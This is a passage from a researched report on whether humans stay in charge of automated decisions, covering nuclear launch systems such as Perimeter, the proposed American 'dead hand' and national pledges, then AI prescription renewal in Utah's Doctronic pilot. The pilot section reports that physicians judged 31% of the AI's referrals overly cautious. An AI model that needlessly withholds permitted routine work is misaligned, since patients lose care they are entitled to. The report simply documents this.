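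On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the bunker near Moscow that received the data. The computer rated the warning highly reliable, and it was too early for radar to confirm or refute it. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he did not trust the new system. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

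The two American cases are better evidence for the value of a second source of data than for the value of human judgement. A program that confirmed an attack only when satellites and radars agreed would have rejected both alarms without starting any bombers' engines.

Petrov's case is better evidence for human judgement, because he drew on knowledge the machine lacked about how a country would begin a nuclear war. However, he could not have launched missiles himself. A report of an attack would have gone to the general staff and then to the political leaders, who might also have waited for radar confirmation, so nobody can say he prevented a war. He told interviewers that he had been far from certain, and that colleagues with a purely military training might have passed the warning on, so the outcome may have depended on who was on duty that night. His reasoning would also have misled him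 if the attack had been a small strike aimed at the Soviet leadership.

None of the three cases shows how well people would recognise a real attack. There has never been one, so an officer who dismissed every alarm would have been right every time so far.

Dismissing an alarm is usually right because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that the chance of an attack on a given night is one in a million, and that the warning system raises a false alarm on one night in a thousand. About 999 alarms in 1,000 would then be false. Even if engineers made false alarms a hundred times rarer, ten alarms in eleven would still be false. (In practice, alarms were far more frequent. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted 147 in 18 months of 1979 and 1980 that officers had to evaluate as possible attacks.) A programmer could build the same scepticism into a machine, but would have to pick a figure for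 the chance of an attack, with no data to estimate it from.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came much closer to removing humans from the launch decision. Its Perimeter system, which went on duty in 1985, was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the leadership. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a few former officials, above all Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on it. He later talked to Blair and to the journalist David Hoffman, whose book *The Dead Hand* (2009) has the fullest account.

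According to that account, the leadership would switch Perimeter on in a crisis. The system then monitored Soviet soil for the light, ground shock and radiation of nuclear explosions, and checked whether the links to the general staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, launch authority passed to a few duty officers, reportedly three, in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders directly to the surviving missiles, with no action needed from the silo crews.

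The designers also considered a version without the duty officers, and Yarynich said that the Soviet leadership rejected it. But Varfolomei Korobushin, a former senior officer of the Soviet missile forces, described an automatic system to American interviewers in the early 1990s. The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but Russia has not published how it works now.

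If Yarynich was right, this is strong evidence that a cap can hold under pressure. Full automation needed only sensors, a few logical conditions and a transmitter, all of which the Soviet Union had already built. The argument for it was about as strong as it could be, because everyone with authority might be dead. Soviet leaders still wanted a person to take the last step. Even so, Perimeter gave the machine more autonomy than any American system had. It determined who held launch authority and supplied a few isolated officers with nearly everything they would know, so it is unclear how much they would really be deciding.

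Yarynich defended Perimeter as a way to buy time. A leader unsure whether an alarm was real could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if it was. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it did nothing to deter the Americans.

The United States met the same danger by keeping people where they might survive a first strike. From 1961 to 1990, Strategic Air Command always had a general in the air, aboard an aircraft that could send the launch orders if the command centres on the ground were destroyed.

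### The proposal for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that such arrangements were no longer enough. An enemy with hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles might leave the president too little time to learn of an attack, decide and send the order. They proposed an automated response system based on AI that would detect the attack and direct the forces according to decisions the president had made in advance.

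In a sense the president would still decide, but in advance, without knowing what the warning would look like. The machine would have to determine whether the conditions in the president's instructions had been met, and machines got this wrong in 1979, 1980 and 1983. The proposal would also reverse the American default, since missiles could launch if the president did nothing.

Most replies were hostile. Luke O'Brien answered in the same online journal, War on the Rocks, that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and wanted AI almost everywhere else in the department, said nuclear command was the one area that gave him pause. Such a system would have no real nuclear attacks to learn from, and an enemy or a third party could try to deceive it. The most basic objection is that a shorter warning time matters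 little to a country whose retaliation doesn't depend on warning.

### What a faster launch would gain

The United States has 14 submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and several of them are always hidden at sea. An enemy that destroyed every silo, bomber base and command post in America could still be hit by their missiles. A president could therefore wait for the warheads to land, find out who had sent them, and respond hours later. Launching at once would mainly keep the 400 or so missiles in silos from being destroyed before they could be used.

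Let *a* be the yearly chance of a real surprise attack and *f* the yearly chance of a false alarm that an automatic system would act on. Let *G* be the gain from responding at once instead of later, and *W* the cost of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Automation pays only if

*a* × *G* > *f* × *W*.

Even if a real attack were ten times as likely as such a false alarm, *G* would have to be more than a tenth of the harm from an accidental nuclear war. That is hard to imagine with submarines at sea. Lowther and McGiffin's best answer is that automation would reduce *a* by showing an enemy that no first strike could prevent retaliation, but an enemy that cannot find the submarines already knows this.

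Competition also puts less pressure on nuclear states to automate than it does on companies. If Russia took its officers out of the launch chain, its missiles would still need about 30 minutes to arrive and American submarines would be as hard to find as before, so the United States would have little reason to do the same.

The argument is weaker where retaliation is less certain. Submarines are no use if nobody with authority survives to give orders, or if the orders cannot reach them. Perimeter was one answer. Britain's is a handwritten letter from the prime minister, kept in a safe aboard each missile submarine, which the commander opens if the government seems to be gone. This leaves the last step to a human commander rather than a machine.

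States with small arsenals and no hidden submarines have more to fear from a first strike. A 2022 North Korean law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system. This probably means that officers have standing orders to launch, since there is no public evidence of a machine that would do it, but the motive is still fear of a first strike, as the argument predicts. India and Pakistan have or are building submarines that can carry nuclear missiles, but the two countries are so close together that they would have only minutes of warning.

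AI could also change the position of the large powers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that if AI could find and track a country's nuclear forces, that country might doubt its ability to strike back, and an arms race could follow. Even the suspicion that its submarines could be found might be enough to make a government see value in a fast launch again. But the memo also says that AI could give leaders more time to decide by processing satellite and radar data faster.

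### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, though their promises vary a good deal in scope. The Arms Control Association collects their statements in a fact sheet, *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. It includes none from North Korea or Israel.

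| Date | Who | What the promise covers |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | US, UK and France, in a paper for the review of the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| December 2024 | US Congress, in Section 1638 of the 2025 defence act | "Positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions |
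| November 2025 | China, in a white paper on arms control | Human beings' "ultimate responsibility", and human control of all relevant weapons systems |
| February 2026 | India | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| May 2026 | US, in its report to the 2026 treaty review | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| 2026 | Russia, in its report to the same review | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgement, with strict oversight by the top leadership |

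Pakistan has said it supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use and wants every nuclear state to endorse the principle. At a 2024 summit in South Korea, it also endorsed the wording of the 2022 paper.

The word "informing" makes that wording much broader than the Biden-Xi statement. Read literally, the wording requires human involvement in the warnings and analysis that reach a president. Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision itself, so a country could automate every step before that decision and still keep the promise.

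The American statute is also narrower than it may sound. In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, Congress says that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the checking of orders and the principle that people carry out the president's decisions. The section sets no penalty and requires no inspections. Congress assumed that the president decides, but did not forbid changing that. In the same section, it welcomed AI as a way to strengthen early warning and make planning more efficient.

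Russia objects to terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. The objection may be convenient for Russia, but it has a basis. According to the Arms Control Association, countries have not agreed on definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and the major nuclear powers are not holding talks on how to apply or enforce the principle of human control. The pledges to keep humans in control are also unverified. Satellites that can count silos cannot show whether a person or a program sends the launch message. The pledges are believable mainly because the governments that made them already had good reasons to keep a human in charge.

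### Attempts to turn the promise into a rule

The American promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch is mostly executive policy, which a later president could drop. Members of Congress from both parties proposed a statutory ban on AI launch decisions in 2023, and Senator Slotkin proposed one again in March 2026 in the *AI Guardrails Act*. In a summary of the bill, her office argued that some decisions must stay with humans "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". A ban on those grounds would not depend on how good the machine was, whereas European aviation regulators would accept a smaller crew if somebody proved it equally safe.

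The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the 2027 defence act would prohibit the use of AI or autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The draft would still allow AI to help choose the targets. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have banned that too, and the text from Gillibrand's office (2026) also classes every use of AI in nuclear command as a "high-consequence" application.

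The House committee's version of the defence act was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon. In July, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) warned in *The NDAA* that the final text could differ substantially from both drafts. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared it with the Senate committee's version. The launch ban was still only a proposal in mid-November, when, according to Ioanes (2026) in *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*, Democrats were still trying to remove a measure on military technology cooperation with Israel.

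No nuclear-armed state voted for the UN's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command, even though it was non-binding. The General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution called for human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems, urged nuclear states to publish policies to that effect, and cited the US-Chinese and French-British pledges. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) records that the remaining nuclear states abstained.

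Three Western governments voted against a text that cited their own promises. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes an American explanation, but it concerns a companion resolution on military AI in general, which the delegation saw as a step towards "a global governance regime". The delegation may have had the same worry about the nuclear resolution. That resolution also covers whole command systems rather than just the launch decision, and it opens by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. A government that fully intends to keep a human in charge could have voted no over either point.

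The General Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for 2026. That June, UN members held their first meeting on military AI under UN auspices, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons have none themselves. On 4 December they called on nuclear-armed states to keep all their weapons under human control, as 95.5 WSB reported in *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

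### What Strategic Command wants from AI

US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, wants to use AI for much of its work other than the launch decision. General Anthony Cotton, who led the command in 2024, said he would like to take a couple of minutes, instead of a couple of hours, to give a president options for carrying out a plan. He also wanted AI to go through surveillance data, much of which goes unused, and to track the state of his forces. At an Air Force conference in March 2025 that Trevithick attended, other officers suggested using AI to predict maintenance needs and follow cybersecurity trends. According to the memo from the Federation of American Scientists, early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI.

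The officers were firm that the president would make the decision, but less firm about the rest of the chain. In Trevithick's summary, humans would always be in the loop "or at least on" it, which is a weaker promise. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and the silo missiles, wanted AI to choose the fastest and most secure path for a message from the president to the forces. He said a human operator would not be able to tell which paths an enemy had compromised. If so, the operator could not really check the machine's choice either. The United States has promised to keep a human in the loop in all cases when executing the president's decision, and sending the order is part of that. The pledge does not define what the human has to do, so it may be enough for an officer to press "send" and let the machine pick the route.

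## Why does a prescription still need a clinician?

The rule that a licensed person must approve a prescription rests on federal law, state law and the threat of lawsuits. That makes it harder to drop than the American policy on nuclear launch, most of which a president could drop without anyone's approval. In January 2026, however, Utah began a trial that is meant to end with an AI system renewing prescriptions mostly by itself, a rare case of a government lifting a limit on what a machine may do.

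### Who may prescribe

Until the late 1930s, Americans could buy almost any drug except narcotics without a prescription. Congress wrote the present rule in the Durham-Humphrey Amendment of 1951. If a drug is too dangerous to use without supervision, a pharmacist may dispense it only on the prescription of "a practitioner licensed by law" to administer it. The pharmacist may refill the prescription only if the prescriber has authorised it, so patients have to ask for a new one when their refills run out.

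Federal law lets the states decide who counts as a practitioner. The states grant licences and punish people who practise medicine without one. Many have extended prescribing to nurse practitioners, physician assistants and, for some drugs, pharmacists. The law firm Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* notes that most state laws assume the licence holder is human. Presumably few legislators considered an alternative.

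The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs and medical devices, and it treats some medical software as a device. It does not regulate the practice of medicine. Once a drug is on the market, a doctor may prescribe it for a condition the FDA never considered.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some advisory software from FDA regulation if a clinician can review the basis for the advice and need not rely on the advice itself. Software that acts without a clinician does not qualify. A company can therefore often avoid FDA review by leaving the last step to a doctor, however good its software is.

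A machine that prescribed without a clinician would be hard to classify under this scheme, because the FDA could regard it as a device and a state could regard it as a practitioner.

### Who answers for a mistake

A patient who sues for malpractice has to show that the clinician owed them a duty of care, fell short of what a competent colleague would have done, and harmed them as a result. The clinician can lose money and insurance cover, and the licensing board can take away their right to work. A program has no licence to revoke, and although the patient can sue the company behind it, American courts have disagreed about whether software is a "product" under the law on defective products. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts had not worked out liability for medical AI, mostly because nobody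 had asked them to.

Drug makers also have a legal reason to want a doctor to decide on each prescription. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, named in a 1966 appeals court decision, the maker of a prescription drug has to warn the doctor about its risks but usually does not have to warn the patient. The doctor is supposed to know both the drug and the patient, and to tell the patient what matters. Some courts made an exception for mass vaccination campaigns, where no doctor was assessing each patient. If an AI system renewed prescriptions by itself, a patient's lawyer could argue for a similar exception.

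### MYCIN against the specialists

For about fifty years, machines have been able to recommend drugs that they are not allowed to order. In the 1970s Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. A doctor answered a series of questions about the patient, and the program applied several hundred if-then rules, which specialists had helped to write, to propose drugs and doses.

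Victor Yu and colleagues published the best-known test of MYCIN in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979. They took ten difficult cases of meningitis from hospital records and collected ten treatment plans for each. One plan came from MYCIN, and another was the treatment the patient had actually received. The rest came from five infectious disease specialists on Stanford's faculty, a fellow training in the field, a resident and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the plans without knowing the source of each. With eight judges and ten cases, the highest possible score was 80 acceptable ratings.

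| Source of the plan | Acceptable ratings out of 80 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 65% |
| Five faculty specialists | 50, 48, 46, 44 and 34 | 42.5% to 62.5% |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 | 60% |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 57.5% |
| Resident | 36 | 45% |
| Medical student | 24 | 30% |

MYCIN did about as well as the specialists, and the drugs it chose covered every treatable organism. Its lead over the best specialist means little because there were only ten cases. The judges disagreed with each other so much that neither MYCIN nor anyone it was compared with scored above 65%.

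Hospitals never used MYCIN to treat patients, probably because it was impractical. They had no electronic records for the program to read, so a doctor had to type in the answers to its questions, which could take half an hour. It covered only a few kinds of infection, and somebody would have had to keep its rules up to date. People also asked who would be liable for its mistakes, and uncertainty about this is a common explanation for why it wasn't used. But the law is very unlikely to have been what stopped it, given these practical obstacles and the fact that its designers meant it only to advise doctors, a role it never got.

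The 1979 test also covered only part of a doctor's job, because people had collected the findings that MYCIN used to choose drugs. A program in Leeds came closer to ordinary practice in 1972, when Tim de Dombal and colleagues tried it on 304 patients who arrived with abdominal pain. It made the right diagnosis in about 92% of cases, compared with about 80% for the most senior doctor involved, though doctors again supplied the findings.

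Software has since become part of everyday prescribing, mainly by warning about allergies, doses and interactions. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were trivial, so overriding them may have been reasonable, but the overrides show that clinicians were not simply accepting whatever the software proposed.

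### A sedation machine that few hospitals bought

Sedasys, a machine made by Johnson & Johnson, got much further than MYCIN. It gave patients propofol, a sedative that can stop a person's breathing, during a colonoscopy or a similar examination of the stomach. In the United States, an anaesthesiologist or nurse anaesthetist usually gives this drug.

Sedasys tracked the patient's oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It also prompted the patient through an earpiece to squeeze a handset, and treated a slow response as a sign of too much sedation. It could reduce or stop the sedative by itself, but only the medical team could raise the dose. In a trial with 1,000 patients, those on Sedasys had less trouble with low oxygen than those sedated by doctors and nurses with older drugs. The trial did not compare Sedasys with propofol given by an anaesthesiologist, the specialist it would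 have displaced.

The FDA refused to approve Sedasys in 2010, although its advisers had voted in favour. Anaesthesiologists opposed the machine. The FDA approved it in 2013, but hospitals could use it only for light to moderate sedation of healthy adults, with an anaesthesia professional immediately available. According to press reports, Sedasys cost about $150 per procedure, compared with as much as $2,000 for an anaesthesiologist. Johnson & Johnson still sold few machines and withdrew the product in 2016.

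No law kept hospitals from buying Sedasys. Resistance from anesthesia specialists probably hurt sales, and the rule that one had to be nearby reduced the savings. But many American doctors and patients were used to deeper sedation than the machine could give. It did less than its customers wanted, so its poor sales are weak evidence that people held back a capable machine.

### Why insulin pumps may choose the dose

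People with type 1 diabetes need insulin every day, and too much of it can kill them within hours. Yet regulators have let machines take over more of the dosing. In 2013 the FDA approved a pump that stopped delivering insulin when a sensor showed low blood sugar. In 2016 it approved one that adjusted the background dose every few minutes, after a three-month trial in which none of the 124 participants had a severe episode of low blood sugar. By the end of 2019 a pump could also give extra doses to correct high blood sugar. The iLet, which the FDA cleared in 2023, needs only the wearer's weight to start and a rough description of each meal.

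The drug's danger therefore doesn't explain why prescribing stayed with clinicians. A better explanation is that the pump took over decisions that patients, not clinicians, had been making. A doctor prescribes the insulin and the pump, but the patient used to choose each dose, several times a day and with no help while asleep. Automating those choices put nobody's job or licence at stake.

Errors are also easier to correct. The sensor takes a reading every few minutes, so a pump that gives slightly too little insulin can soon give more. If the automation fails, the wearer can go back to choosing doses by hand. Trials can measure the result directly as the share of the day that blood sugar stays within a safe range. In a six-month trial published in 2019, that share rose from 61% to 71% with an automated pump and did not improve in the comparison group.

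The pumps gained autonomy in steps as they proved reliable, which is what the coupling claim predicts. Doctors still kept their authority because it applies to the prescription rather than to each dose.

### What Utah agreed to

The law gives the decision to renew a prescription to a clinician. In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive state rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product under agreed conditions, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. In October 2025 the office signed a 12-month agreement, which can be extended once, with Doctronic, a company that offers a health chatbot and video visits with doctors. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the agreement on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) and called Doctronic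 the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills.

To renew a prescription through Doctronic, a patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and pays $4. Doctronic's system compares the photograph with pharmacy data from the national network Surescripts. The patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and whether the drug is working. If everything fits its guidelines, the system renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The system may renew only about 190 drugs, which exclude controlled substances and injections, and it may not start a new drug or change a dose.

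The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is signed despite its title. The state's licensing division promised not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice, and not to discipline a clinician whose only part in a renewal is to be "the named prescriber". The agreement therefore puts a nominal cap in writing, since a prescription can carry the name of a clinician who never considered it. The waiver does not cover federal law, and patients can still sue.

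The state planned to relax the review in three phases. Doctronic's physicians check the first 250 requests in each class of drugs before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that they check only a sample, which the agreement sets at 5% to 10% a month. Later descriptions, such as Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, count the requests by drug class. The agreement itself refers to the first 250 patients without mentioning classes, which would be a much weaker condition. The drug list has about nine classes, so counting by class would require about 2,250 reviews before every class had completed the first phase.

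Even the stricter count is only a modest test for rare errors. If the system makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 renewals, it has a 78% chance (0.999 to the power of 250) of getting through its first 250 without one, and a 29% chance of getting through all 1,250. That many renewals is enough to reveal a system that errs often, but one that makes rare but dangerous mistakes could well pass.

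### The results so far

In May the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. When it recommended renewal, the reviewing physician agreed 91% of the time and otherwise wanted more information, such as laboratory results. Physicians thought 31% of the referrals were overly cautious. The state's AI office said it welcomed this caution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it.

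Doctronic usually cites a higher figure, 97% agreement. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, a second physician reviewed any renewal that the first did not accept, and the 97% includes every case that either physician accepted. The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had collected. Their agreement shows that the AI drew sensible conclusions from that information, but not how often it missed something in the patient's medical record. To find that out, the state would have to give the same requests to independent clinicians who could see the records.

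On 22 October the radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published data that Doctronic had reported to the state. *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), on the physician Azra Bihorac's site Nonalgorithmic, summarises the data. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns.

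If the reviewed renewals were the ones the AI completed, the 13 cases are a little over 2% of them. That is consistent with Doctronic's 97%, since neither physician accepted the renewal in the remaining 3%. The same record can sound reassuring or worrying depending on which figure comes first. The low number of completed renewals is harder to interpret, because some patients may have given up, asked for drugs that were not on the list, or needed a doctor. A system that completes about a quarter of requests saves less work than its promoters hoped, though the low rate may also reflect proper caution.

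Doctronic has also reported no adverse events. But the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare, so for most of this period a physician approved every renewal before it was sent. The safety record therefore reflects the AI and the physician working together, and does not show what will happen when physicians no longer approve each renewal.

Doctronic has had little outside scrutiny. Nonalgorithmic reports that ten volunteer clinicians, rather than an official auditor, are reviewing the company's figures for the state. An outside firm's security test found weaknesses that a determined user might exploit. On its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy judged that these weaknesses were unlikely to harm typical users.

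### What an ordinary renewal is worth

Supporters of the pilot point to the harm patients suffer when they stop taking their medicine. By a common estimate, this causes about 125,000 American deaths a year and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable spending. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting the prescription. Some of that friction is the price of the drug, which a faster renewal does not change. Still, about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Doctronic charges $39 for a video visit with a doctor, almost ten times the price of an automated renewal. After the first three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefits because it had planned to measure most of them in later phases.

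The better argument for the pilot is that ordinary renewals often get little attention. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes clinics where a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with limited review of recent tests. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients whose records they cannot see. Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records, without asking the prescriber. A program that asks every patient about side effects could be an improvement on a tired doctor clearing a queue. To the extent that this description is right, the human check on renewals was already partly a formality before AI was involved.

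In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately. Its chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's condition has changed after six months. He gave the example of blood thinners, which are on Doctronic's list and become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*).

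Laboratory results are the most serious gap. A blood test may show that a patient needs a different dose of a thyroid or heart failure drug, but Surescripts shows only what the pharmacy dispensed. In August, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that they had found nothing in the public materials to show that the system had access to test results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see", they wrote, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic. The AI can ask whether a patient has had the test, but the patient may not know the result.

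The state conceded much of this in its memorandum. It accepted that emergency doctors and pharmacists have advantages that compensate, such as meeting the patient, and that a long medical record matters most in chronic disease. But it decided not to require access to records. Instead, Doctronic would have to encourage patients to share their records or take a free video visit, and note their reasons if they declined. The state argued that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes the thyroid drug levothyroxine, or with the memorandum's own proposal to require blood tests for patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone.

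Regulators proposed other limits after the doctors complained. Doctronic would have to drop flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and screen patients on blood thinners for signs of bleeding before each refill. Those patients would also have to see a physician after about 90 days. Regulators can tighten limits even after they have started loosening them, as they proposed to do here for the riskiest drugs while the pilot continued.

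A quick calculation shows why the two sides can disagree about the same results. Suppose a physician's review costs $10 and catches a safety concern in 2% of renewals, so each catch costs $500. That is expensive if the typical concern is minor, and the state's early reports rated the disagreements between the AI and the physicians as no more than a minor-to-moderate risk. But if one catch in a hundred prevents a fatal bleed, the reviews cost $50,000 per bleed prevented, which is very cheap.

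Both sides' figures leave out what else happens during a renewal visit. Doctors use an expiring prescription to get patients to come in, and then check for other problems. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, warns that automated renewals could lead patients to lose this contact. That risk applies only to patients who have a doctor.

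### Who is liable in Utah

When a physician renews the wrong drug, the patient knows whom to blame. When Doctronic's AI does so in Utah, the responsibility might lie with the company, with the clinician whose name is on the prescription, with a physician who reviewed earlier cases, or with the pharmacy. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy covering its AI. But its terms of service stated that the company could not be held liable for malpractice, denied any doctor-patient relationship, and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Under those terms, a patient who pays $4 a renewal could normally recover at most $200.

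In May the state proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice waiver and stop applying the other limits to renewals, because its AI was in effect exercising clinical judgement. The article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* still described terms that denied a doctor-patient relationship, capped damages and sent disputes to individual arbitration. A court might refuse to enforce such terms, but a patient would have to pay a lawyer to challenge them.

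The agreement also excuses Doctronic's AI from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. This could make a claim harder to prove, although Doctronic promised to log the system's decisions.

### Why nobody stopped it

The board learned of the pilot only after it had started. Eleven of its 14 members signed the April letter, and the state refused their request the next day. Officials answered in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They also reminded the members that the board's role was advisory. The two sides have formed a joint working group. The consumer group Public Citizen has also called for a suspension, without success.

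Pilots' unions can strike, and an airline that wanted to fly with one pilot would need approval from several authorities. Utah's doctors had no comparable way to block a change. Once the AI office and the licensing division had agreed to waive the state's rules, the only remaining barrier was federal law, which is effective only if someone enforces it.

*AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) argues that Doctronic's system meets the definition of a medical device in FDA guidance. Doctronic and Utah answer that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. By April the FDA had made no public comment on the pilot. In July a spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots and was committed to encouraging innovation. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

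European regulators wanted evidence that reduced crews were as safe as two pilots before any airline tried them. In Utah, several medical professionals reviewed Doctronic's plan in advance, but the company's main evidence was its own study of 500 telehealth visits, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. The study did not test renewals. Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the state should have demanded such data before the launch. He favours a licensing system for AI with national standards, like the one American medicine adopted for doctors in the early twentieth century.

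### From renewals to first prescriptions

Mello considers most of the drugs in the Doctronic pilot low-risk, but she has warned of "scope creep", in which people approve one use of AI and soon end up with much more of it. Utah has since allowed a second company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric drugs. Doctronic's founders want to add more medicines, including injectable diabetes drugs, if their system proves safe.

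In October 2026 Utah went beyond renewals and approved a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne creams and other treatments applied to the skin, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. Physicians review the system's work in three stages, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) notes that doctors must still review every case, so headlines about prescriptions "without a doctor" are misleading for now, although patients do skip the visit. A first prescription requires a diagnosis, so it is a bigger step than a renewal, though a mistake with an acne cream usually does little harm.

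The state announced the acne pilot along with one for physical therapy after childbirth, and brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Critics had complained about the lack of independent evaluation since the spring.

Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies, and Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many of the bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. The institute's health policy director, Adam Meier, told the Associated Press that resistance comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. Doctors, like pilots, do have an interest in keeping their work, but that doesn't answer doctors' point about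 missing test results.

Some states have instead reserved professional roles for people. Illinois banned AI from providing therapy in 2025, though therapists may use it for support tasks. Since January 2026 California has prohibited AI products from implying that they hold a health care licence, and Oregon has reserved nursing titles for humans. The California and Oregon laws restrict how AI is presented more than the tasks it may perform.

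In Congress, Representative David Schweikert's Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. The bill had not left committee by April 2026. It is stricter than Utah's approach in one respect, because the system would need authorisation from the FDA as well as the state. Based on what the FDA said in July, no AI chatbot would have qualified.

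## Where else did caps hold, and where did they fall?

Caps have a more mixed record in trains, sport, lifts, road vehicles and conventional weapons than in cockpits, nuclear command and prescribing. In several of these fields, much the same machine replaced people in one city or league but not in another, which makes it easier to see what decided whether the cap held. These five fields were also hand-picked, so they cannot show how often caps survive in general.

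### Metro trains with and without staff

London's Victoria line opened in 1968 with trains that drive themselves between stations. The operator closes the doors and presses two buttons, and the train pulls away, obeys the signals and stops at the next platform. Every train still carries an operator. In 1983, Lille, in northern France, opened a metro with no staff on its trains, and dozens of cities have since done the same.

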